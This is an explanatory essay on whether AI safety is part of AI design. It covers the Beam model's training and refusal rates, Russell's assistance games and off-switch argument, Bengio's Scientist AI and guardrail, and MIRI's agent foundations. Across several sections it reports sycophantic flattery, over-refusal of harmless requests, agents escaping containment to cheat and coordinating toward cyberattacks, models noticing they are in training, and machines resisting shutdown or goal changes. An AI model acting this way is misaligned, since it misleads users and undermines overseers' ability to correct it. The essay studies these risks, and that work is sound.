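# Whether AI safety is part of AI design or a separate subject

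## What it means for safety to be part of AI design or separate from it

AI safety is research whose stated purpose is to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend), testing, and robustness to odd or hostile inputs. Some researchers hold that making a system safe is part of designing it, so an unsafe system is just a badly designed one. Others hold that safety needs its own methods, people and tests, because those whose job is to make a system more capable will tend to neglect safety or judge their own work leniently.

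The idea that safety is part of designing an AI system is vague unless we specify what designing involves. A developer makes many decisions between the first sketch and release, and safety can be a consideration in nearly all of them.

### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes these stages for Beam, a current language model.

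Designers choose a model's architecture, the plan of its network, before training begins. Most current models are transformers, which consist of layers of simple computing units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. A mechanism called attention lets the network give some words of the input more importance than others. Beam has 501.3 billion weights and uses 23.4 billion of them for any one token (a word or a piece of one). Reflection AI tested each proposed change to its pretraining recipe on a series of smaller models. It kept a change if the models reached the same accuracy with less computation and if stability and test scores did not suffer. These criteria did not include a safety property. Someone who thinks safety is part of the definition of an AI system would want it included at this stage or earlier, when designers state what the system is supposed to achieve.

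In pretraining, the network gains its knowledge by predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens in under four weeks on 6,144 processors. The main safety decision at this stage is what to leave out of the text, and Reflection AI filtered out harmful content and personal information. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that models readily learn harmful information in training, so the choice of data might shape both what they know and how they tend to act.

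A pretrained model can continue a text but has no settled way of behaving until post-training gives it one. Developers first show the model examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), then let it attempt tasks and reward the better attempts (reinforcement learning). When the rewards come from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of what users notice as safety, such as a refusal to help build a weapon, comes from post-training. Too much safety training makes a model decline harmless requests as well, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends setting a minimum average safety score and looking for the most helpful model, on average, that meets it. The guide also describes a cruder method, which adds the two scores together with weights. This method lets a large enough gain in helpfulness make up for a loss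 of safety, even one that takes the safety score below that minimum. Both methods use averages, which can stay high even if one response in a million does great damage.

Reflection AI split Beam's post-training in two. It trained one copy of a partly trained model in programming, science and computer use to make an "agentic teacher", and another copy for safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness to make an "alignment teacher". It then trained a single model to imitate both.

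Tests before release include red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find its failures. Reflection AI tested its model Beam itself and also brought in outside companies, including Gray Swan and Irregular. On Reflection AI's own benchmarks, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add further safeguards at release, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limits on what the system can access, and staff who watch for abuse. Beam is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and most of those safeguards don't come with the download. The developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them. Only the safety built into the weights remains, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can remove that too, more easily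 than with a closed model.

### Capabilities and alignment

A system's capabilities are what it is able to do, regardless of what anyone uses it for. A system can fail because it lacks the capabilities it needs or because it pursues the wrong goal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has one example of a model lacking skill and another of a model that probably has the wrong goal. In the first, a model without step-by-step reasoning was given a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. The answer is a coffee bean. The model answered "sugar cube" and explained at some length why this fitted. Its goal was fine, but it couldn't solve the riddle. In the second example, a user asks what a model thinks of a haiku whose last line has six syllables instead of the required five. The model praises the poem and does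 not mention the fault. This is probably because RLHF rewards responses that people like, and people like praise, so the model seeks approval when the user wanted an opinion.

When a model praises the metre of a faulty poem, the problem probably lies in what its training rewards, but a model that cannot count syllables would give the same reply. To check, the developer can ask the model to count the syllables in a separate conversation. If it counts correctly but still praises the faulty poem, more skill will not help, and the developer has to change what the training rewards.

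Sometimes alignment can't be tested separately from capability. Suppose a user wants a chess program to win. If alignment means doing what the user wants, every gain in playing strength is also a gain in alignment. We could instead define alignment by what a system is trying to do, so that a weak program that tries to win is fully aligned. But this distinction is hard to apply to a traditional chess program, which scores positions with a formula and picks moves that lead to high scores. If the formula overrates the queen, the program may keep losing games to save it. We could say that the program lacks skill or that it pursues the wrong goal, keeping queens instead of winning. Either way, the programmer fixes the problem by correcting the same number in the formula.

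Safety and design become separate again when the user of a game-playing program wants anything besides winning. A program that could also win by tampering with the record of the position would win more games, but its user would not want it to win that way.

Safety and capability overlap in several parts of Reflection AI's Beam. Its alignment teacher learned to answer factual questions only when it knew the answer, since training that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. Reflection AI classes this as alignment, but a buyer would surely call a model that knows the limits of its knowledge more capable. Practice in general tool use, which looks like a plain skill, also went mostly to the alignment teacher. When Reflection AI enlarged that teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion weights and kept the safety training the same, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7 percent,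 because the larger network was better at telling dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

### Four questions in one

The line between capabilities and alignment is blurred in places, but that does not make the whole dispute empty. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* criticises debates of this sort for reducing a lot of complexity to single quantities to maximise. The essay is about whether interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a trained model) speeds up capabilities, and sorting research by its effects is hard. The same criticism applies to the question of whether safety is "part of" AI design, which combines at least four questions.

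One question is whether the definition of "a good AI system" already includes safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with bridges, where not falling down is part of the job, supports the view that it does. Someone who defines intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals, will say it doesn't.

Another is about techniques. Here Beam is good evidence that the same methods can serve both ends, because Reflection AI gave its two teachers a similar recipe of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and well over half of the alignment teacher's examples came from material it shared with the agentic one. The company even describes the spread of behaviours under reinforcement learning with a single equation, borrowed from population genetics:

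$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

L is the log-odds that the model shows a given behaviour, π is the share of its attempts that show it, g is how much better than the alternatives the reward function scores it, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour spreads if it scores better than the alternatives and dies out if it scores worse. Change is fastest when about half the attempts show the behaviour, and a behaviour that never appears cannot grow. The equation treats skills and vices alike. With the constant fitted on one run, Reflection AI predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, and a companion equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor). The faults it reports suppressing with such forecasts are mild, such as needless formatting.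 A model that misbehaves only when it expects nobody to notice would be a harder case, because the fault might never appear in the scored attempts.

Whether the same people should do both design and safety work is a separate question. One reason to combine the roles is that the people who build a model know it best and can change it. Those who favor separate roles usually cite computer security, where any programmer could in principle write secure code, but secure systems tend to come from places where security is some team's main job. The two kinds of work also involve different habits of mind, since most machine-learning work tries to raise average performance, while much safety work looks for the rare worst case.

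A safety test is independent if it played no part in training the model, so that training did not shape the model to pass it. This does not depend on who runs the test. An outside company's test loses its independence if the developer trains on the results, and a developer's own test can be independent if it is kept out of training. Reflection AI, for example, used two automated judges on tasks from professional office work. One checked whether a piece of work met the written criteria, and the other checked whether it achieved the actual purpose. Disagreements between them exposed tasks that a model could cheat on, and the company repaired or dropped those tasks before training. This improved the training, but because the judges had helped shape it, they could not later provide independent evidence about the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem with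 monitors, which can become unreliable when developers optimise a system on the monitors' scores.

Someone can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Reflection AI used much the same techniques for capability and for safety, but still paid for outside testing. A bridge engineer can insist that stability is part of bridge-building and also want an inspector who does not work for the builder. Conversely, a researcher might think that intelligence has nothing to do with good goals, and conclude that the people who train the model should work on its goals themselves because good goals will not develop automatically.

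### How separate the research literatures are

Published papers give a rough idea of how far safety research has become a subject of its own. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with models that fail on noise and outliers, meaning slightly corrupted or unusual data. Others dealt with attacks, poor monitoring, or learning agents that try dangerous actions while they explore. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a natural extension of the older fields of reliability engineering, control theory, and cybersecurity. Their search terms favored that conclusion, because they searched for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and robustness to noise is a reliability problem almost by definition. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only papers that gave the need for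 safe AI as a motive.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put ordinary reliability in a separate class. Their concern is how little safety research addresses racism, but their count has other uses. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Even under this definition, safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 percent of papers to 6.4 percent. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 percent of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with control, scheming, biological risk or tests for dangerous capabilities, although loss of control and biological weapons are prominent in public debate.

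Of those safety papers, 97.1 percent appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. This shows some integration, but the same conferences published about 97.5 percent of all the papers in the sample, so safety papers were distributed much like AI papers in general. The remaining conferences were devoted to ethics, so the sample included no specialist safety conference. It also excluded the reports and forum posts in which much safety work appears.

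Estimates of the field's size vary widely. *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12 percent of papers at top AI venues in 2025, nearly double the figure that Silva and Oduro give. The Emerging Technology Observatory found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, which its *Still a drop in the bucket* puts at about 2 percent of AI research, even with a very broad definition of safety. The percentage is low partly because the observatory compares safety with all AI research, not just papers at leading conferences.

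Many of the institutions that publish the most on AI safety are also large centres of AI research as a whole. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the universities with the most safety articles include Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua, MIT and Stanford, and the leading companies include Microsoft and IBM.

It is less clear whether the same people write both kinds of paper. The best-known evidence of a split concerns the divide between safety and ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one of the two fields. The study excluded all other papers from an initial set of 102,329, so it cannot show how often safety researchers also work on making models more capable.

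## Assistance games and Scientist AI: changing what AI is designed to do

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that AI researchers have been trying to build the wrong kind of machine, and that safety work on such machines cannot correct this mistake. He proposes a machine that serves people's goals without knowing at the outset what those goals are. The mathematical model for this is called an assistance game. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a machine that makes predictions and has no goals. Both proposals would make safety part of the definition of what the field is trying to build.

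### The argument against fixed objectives

By the standard definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. Designers supply an objective, such as winning at chess or shortening a journey, and the machine finds a good way to reach it.

Russell's next premise is that people never manage to state everything they care about. Russell (2014) explained in *Of myths and moonshine* that these omissions do harm because a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a program might divide 100 hours of factory time between production and maintenance, with an objective that counts only this month's output. Every hour of maintenance takes an hour from production, so the program sets maintenance to zero. The claim is limited to "often" because the objective gives the program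 no reason to change a variable that doesn't compete with output, such as the colour of the walls.

A weak program might never discover that it can cut maintenance, but a better one will, so the same omission does more damage as capability grows. Russell therefore blames the standard definition of intelligence, and not just careless designers, because under that definition the program that wrecks the factory is the more intelligent of the two.

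His comparison with bridges depends on this argument. A bridge that falls down has failed at its purpose, but a machine that pursues a badly stated objective with bad results still meets the standard definition, so an unsafe AI system counts as a failed one only under a different definition.

Russell's essay was a reply to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier argued that if someone invents a cheap drone that kills people, it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm send it out, so society has to control the drones. On this view, the solution doesn't depend mainly on AI designers or AI safety researchers. That seems right about drones, but many AI systems now act through an ordinary network connection, which is harder to restrict. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on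 tasks and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, such as cyberattacks.

Russell concludes that safety cannot be added afterwards. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it treats AI systems as things that simply arrive, like an alien spaceship that researchers must make safe after it has landed. He wants systems that are safe by construction, with mathematical guarantees, so that no testing is necessary if the designers do their job right.

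This is the weakest step. Unlike the people meeting the spaceship, AI developers choose the training data and the rewards, and they can retrain the system if they dislike the result. Safety training also has measurable effects, as the refusal rates of Reflection AI's Beam show. Russell answers that companies have picked a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. He compares them to an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, then complains when the regulator asks for proof that the birds won't eat the passengers. So the disagreement is partly about the standard of evidence. Adding safety later can make a system less harmful, but nobody has shown that it can provide the kind of proof Russell wants.

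Russell proposes that regulators define some clearly unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission, and require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not behave in these ways. As a backup, he suggests a detector that users can't remove and an off switch.

### How an assistance game works

An assistance game has two players, a human and a machine, who share one payoff. Only the human knows what the payoff is. At the start, chance draws a value θ from a set of possible goals and reveals it to the human. At each step t both players act, both receive the same reward, and the situation changes. Their joint score is the expected total reward

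$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each reward depends on θ as well as on the situation and what both players do. The human's strategy can depend on θ. The machine's strategy can depend only on what has happened so far.

The machine's score depends on θ, not on what the human reports, so it gains nothing by flattering or fooling the human. In RLHF, by contrast, the reward is the human's approval, so fooling the human can increase the reward. The machine in an assistance game gains by learning θ, which it can do by asking the human or watching what the human does. Until it has learned more, it has reason to leave alone any part of the world whose value to the human is uncertain.

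The designers have to supply a set of possible goals, a probability for each, and a model of how people with those goals behave, but they no longer have to write a complete objective.

### The off switch

Russell regards the off switch as the core of the control problem. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the objective once it is off. In an assistance game, the machine can have a reason to let people switch it off.

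Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts without asking, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the machine off. A human who never errs allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

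Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e:

$$0.6(1-e)(10)+0.4\,e(-10)=6-10e$$

Deferring to the human is worth 6 − 10e, where e is the human's error rate, and acting is worth 2, so deferring is better than acting when e is below 0.4. If the human is wrong 20 percent of the time, deferring is worth 4, twice as much as acting.

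The threshold of 0.4 is also the machine's own chance of doing harm if it acts alone. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring is better than acting when e is less than 1 − p, so the machine should defer to people who make fewer mistakes than it would. If e is also greater than p, the human would do more harm than good, and the machine should switch itself off instead. When p is 1, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10e, so a machine certain that the action is good gains nothing by deferring and loses something if the human ever errs.

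### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, most of them on small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues built a far larger one modelled on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human and an assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the plan. The world measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and allows more than 10^400 goals. The players share a reward of +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each mistake.

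Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. To make training easier, they then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which raised its share of the house from 2.2 to 3.5 percent. This change reintroduced a conflict of interest that the game was supposed to remove. They warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could collect the rewards itself.

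Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. That search requires knowing what each move leads to and how good it is, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts which block belongs in each location and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions.

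A simulated human working alone completed 70.8 percent of each test house on average, placing or breaking 200 blocks. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the pair completed 79.8 percent. The human placed or broke 158 blocks, and the assistant built 27 percent of the house. The best PPO assistant built 7.2 percent.

Simulating the human was itself difficult, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions. Two were trained purely to earn reward, so they behaved roughly like rational builders. They predicted real players' actions badly and worked much too fast, finishing 79 and 82 percent of a house in three minutes, when real people finished 25 percent. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted actions well but were too slow, probably because their small errors accumulated. The best version combined imitation with planning. It finished 26 percent in three minutes and 91 percent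 in twenty, compared with 95 percent for people.

Using that version, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones:

| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the human's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
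| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also found AssistanceZero more helpful than the fine-tuned assistant. Each player built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, when someone broke a block or two of a wall that was too high, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

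These results show that assistance games can work at a scale where many people had dismissed them as unworkable. They are weaker evidence that assistance games beat current methods. The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, whereas commercial language models learn from vast numbers of examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not test RLHF, because it fits the game poorly. The study measured helpfulness, not safety. The assistant removed a wall after a correction, which is a mild form of deference, but no one tried to switch it off when it had something to gain by continuing.

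Laidlaw and colleagues outline, but have not tested, a way to apply the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Because the task might take several messages to explain, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less from fooling the simulated user, because the judge would be given the real task. But the judge is also a language model, and an assistant could learn to fool it instead.

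### Objections to assistance games

One objection is that the machine stops deferring once it has learned enough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Under the formula above, a machine at p = 0.6 defers to anyone who errs less than 40 percent of the time. Once it has watched people long enough to reach p = 0.99, it defers only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time, and few people are that reliable.

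If a machine is right about what people want, they are better off when it acts without asking. But if the designers left the true goal out of the set of possible goals, more evidence will only make the machine confident in the best of the wrong ones, and it will stop deferring when it most needs correcting. Russell started from the premise that people can't write down a complete objective. Writing down a set of possible objectives that is sure to include the right one is easier, but it is the same kind of requirement.

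Russell stresses that real humans are also irrational. A machine designed on the assumption that people act rationally will misread their mistakes as preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed this in Minecraft by learning from recordings of real players, with good results from only 18 sessions with five people. But those players only had to copy a plan in front of them. People seldom have such a plan for their lives, and their preferences change. Russell counts changing preferences among the major philosophical problems, because a machine might satisfy people by manipulating them into wanting something easier to provide. The formal game leaves this problem out because it draws θ once at the start and the machine can't change it.

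The theory is also less developed for settings with many people and many machines. Russell expects that machines would cooperate if they were all trying to help, but as of 2024 nobody had stated this precisely or proved it.

The practical objection is that the leading AI systems were not built as assistance games. Russell replies that industries sometimes choose the wrong technology, although he conceded in 2024 that assistance games were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. He also thinks language models make matters worse because they learn by imitating people, who pursue goals, so a good imitator is likely to acquire goals of its own. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it, which is a normal goal for a human but not for a machine.

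The plan to use assistance games on language models would keep the imitation stage and replace only part of the training that follows. If he is right, the model might therefore pick up human goals before the game begins. The assistance game would then be a useful improvement to post-training, but it would fall well short of the new definition of AI that Russell asked for.

### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

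Russell also sees promise in machines that do not act, such as a program that only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. Such a program could be very useful and would be unable to lie. Bengio wants something similar for questions about the world in general. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Like Russell, they think imitating human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. They add that training on people's approval then rewards the model for how its answers affect people. Their design is meant to prevent implicit agency from arising in either way.

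To avoid imitating people, Scientist AI changes the form of its training data. Suppose a web page states that a dam is safe. The system records who wrote this and when, and treats the dam's safety as an unknown. The page is evidence that the dam is safe, but it is also evidence for other explanations, such as that the author owns the dam. A claim is itself recorded as fact only if it comes from a direct measurement, a computer calculation or a proof. In the same way, when someone writes a sentence begging not to die, the system records that they wrote it. The system has to explain the sentence and has no reason to copy it.

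The system then learns to estimate the probability of a statement given all this evidence. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting with initial degrees of belief and shifting them toward the hypotheses that best explain the data. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a proof sketch. The predictor estimates the probability of each, and people can read the chain of statements.

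To guard against the second route, training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail can make itself true by causing a run on the bank. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy in such cases could learn to steer the world toward whatever is easiest to predict. Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of past data, so it receives no reward of this kind. It may still predict the effects of its own forecasts. If "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would each come true if published, separate code chooses between them by a published rule, such as taking the less harmful one.

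A guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the system gives the answer and if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if the difference in log-odds reaches a threshold α:

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha$$

Here Q is the predictor's estimate, and the logit of a probability q is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). The logit rises by about 0.7 when a risk goes from 1 to 2 percent, and also when it goes from one in a million to two in a million, so the rule is strict about rare disasters. Many small increases could still add up to a large one, and Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designers of an actual system to prevent this.

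### LawZero's safety case

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of H above a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into bands with about the same training error, and prove that

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

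R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors up to a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong judgements per user. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

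They call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence, but the example relies heavily on it. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so one learned error, such as mistaking flattery for kindness, could produce thousands of errors in the same direction. The true share might be small but still far larger than 10^−20,000.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could make them more common only by coincidence. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the theorem, not a result. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose to train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, which could disprove the argument but not prove it.

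The case also covers less than its title suggests. It measures danger by the honest posterior, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, the predictor can miss it and still count as safe. It also excludes isolated honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make sure that a model's answers reflect what it has learned. The Explainer helps with beliefs that the system can put into words, but other beliefs might stay hidden in the network.

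LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, Scientist AI could still be less capable than other systems. Companies train agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and consequence-invariance rules out training the predictor this way. If many useful skills come mainly from such training, Scientist AI will have to get them another way.

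So far LawZero has produced more theory than experiments. The safety case lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into attributed claims, but gives no algorithm for it. LawZero describes one experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance imitated dropout, a technique that some developers use only in training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently there. This is a reason to worry about current models, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

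LawZero now has the means to run larger tests. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). Part of the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). The first working products should follow in 2027, according to Be Giant's enthusiastic magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

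### Turning the predictor into an agent

The obvious objection to Scientist AI is that its users will turn it into an agent, which would not be hard. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. The whole system would then have the goal that the user typed in, even though the predictor itself had none. Russell's original argument would apply to this system in full, because the user will have left something out of the goal and the program will search for actions without regard to what is missing.

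Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this. They would rather put the goal in code that people can read and check than leave it hidden in a network's weights, and they would pass every action through the guardrail. This improves on an agent whose goals nobody can find. An honest predictor could also warn a user about side effects before the program acts, if the user thinks to ask.

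The guardrail is harder to get right when it supervises an agent. Its designers have to define the harm H, and Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They say that H need not be perfect, since the predictor's training does not optimise against it. But an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow is optimising against H, and may find harms that the definition missed. Users who run the system themselves can also remove the guardrail. LawZero is now working on agents built on the predictor, and the safety case does not cover them.

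LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. Bengio set out to build safety into the design of AI, but the first product would be a separate check on systems designed in the usual way. The check would be independent as long as those companies did not train their agents on its outputs.

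## Agent foundations: one theory for how agents work and how to align them

Russell and Bengio each propose a particular kind of machine. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on a more basic problem. They thought nobody understood agents (systems that choose actions to reach goals) well enough to explain how a capable one works or how to make it pursue a chosen goal. They hoped a single theory would answer both questions, and called this research agent foundations.

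MIRI used to call its subject "Friendly AI research". The name suggested work on giving machines good values, but MIRI used it for the whole technical task of making a powerful system that is safe and that people can direct, including deciding what the system should be unable to do. For example, an AI with superhuman skill at nanotechnology might be safer if it understood too little about people to think of deceiving them. MIRI later worked with Russell to introduce the more neutral term "AI alignment", but Russell and others came to use it in a narrower sense, mainly for a system's goals and intentions.

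### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument for treating intelligence and goals as separate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that more or less any level of it could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. He called this claim the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals are like two axes of a graph at right angles.

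Bostrom argues that a machine could plan superbly without realising that counting sand is pointless. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, he says, the machine could lack whatever it takes to grasp them. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a machine that could modify itself and had a strong goal of being stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

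Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how anyone could produce them. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that one team can build the intelligence while another chooses the goal. Similarly, almost any accent can go with almost any language, but a child who learns French in Marseille picks up the local accent along with the grammar. Bostrom makes the same distinction in a footnote, warning that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

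Whether the two jobs can be done separately in practice depends on the design. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives an example where they can. The game-playing program AlphaZero gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the two numbers, the same code learns to lose as skilfully as it would have learned to win. Pretraining forms a language model's knowledge and habits together in the same weights, so afterwards there is no equivalent line of code to edit.

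Bostrom's paper also gives a reason not to leave the choice of goal until last. A capable agent has reason to avoid being switched off, as Russell also stresses, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, since an agent that keeps its goal is more likely to achieve it. A team that builds the intelligence first, with a placeholder goal, may find that the machine resists having that goal replaced.

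### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, set out MIRI's programme by contrasting real agents with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI sends out an action a, and its environment returns an observation o and a reward r. At step k, AIXI chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\dots+r_m\right]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

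The last sum covers every computer program q that would produce these observations and rewards in response to these actions. U is the machine that runs the programs, and ℓ(q) is a program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. If only two programs fitted everything so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12, the shorter would have four times the weight, and AIXI would give them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. The rest of the formula selects the action with the highest expected total reward up to the final step m, assuming the best choices afterwards.

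No computer can run AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant accept this because a theory can explain something without being a practical program. They object that AIXI is outside its world, like someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in mind. Nothing in the game can alter the player's brain.

A robot is part of the world it acts on. It is much smaller than that world and made of the same materials, so other things can damage, copy or predict it, and it can modify itself. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since tried to state precisely how AIXI fails as a model of embedded agents and to prove that these failures occur. They focus on a version of AIXI that predicts its own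 actions as well as its observations.

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four overlapping problems: how an embedded agent chooses actions, models the world, builds successors, and keeps its own parts working toward its goals.

### Choosing an action

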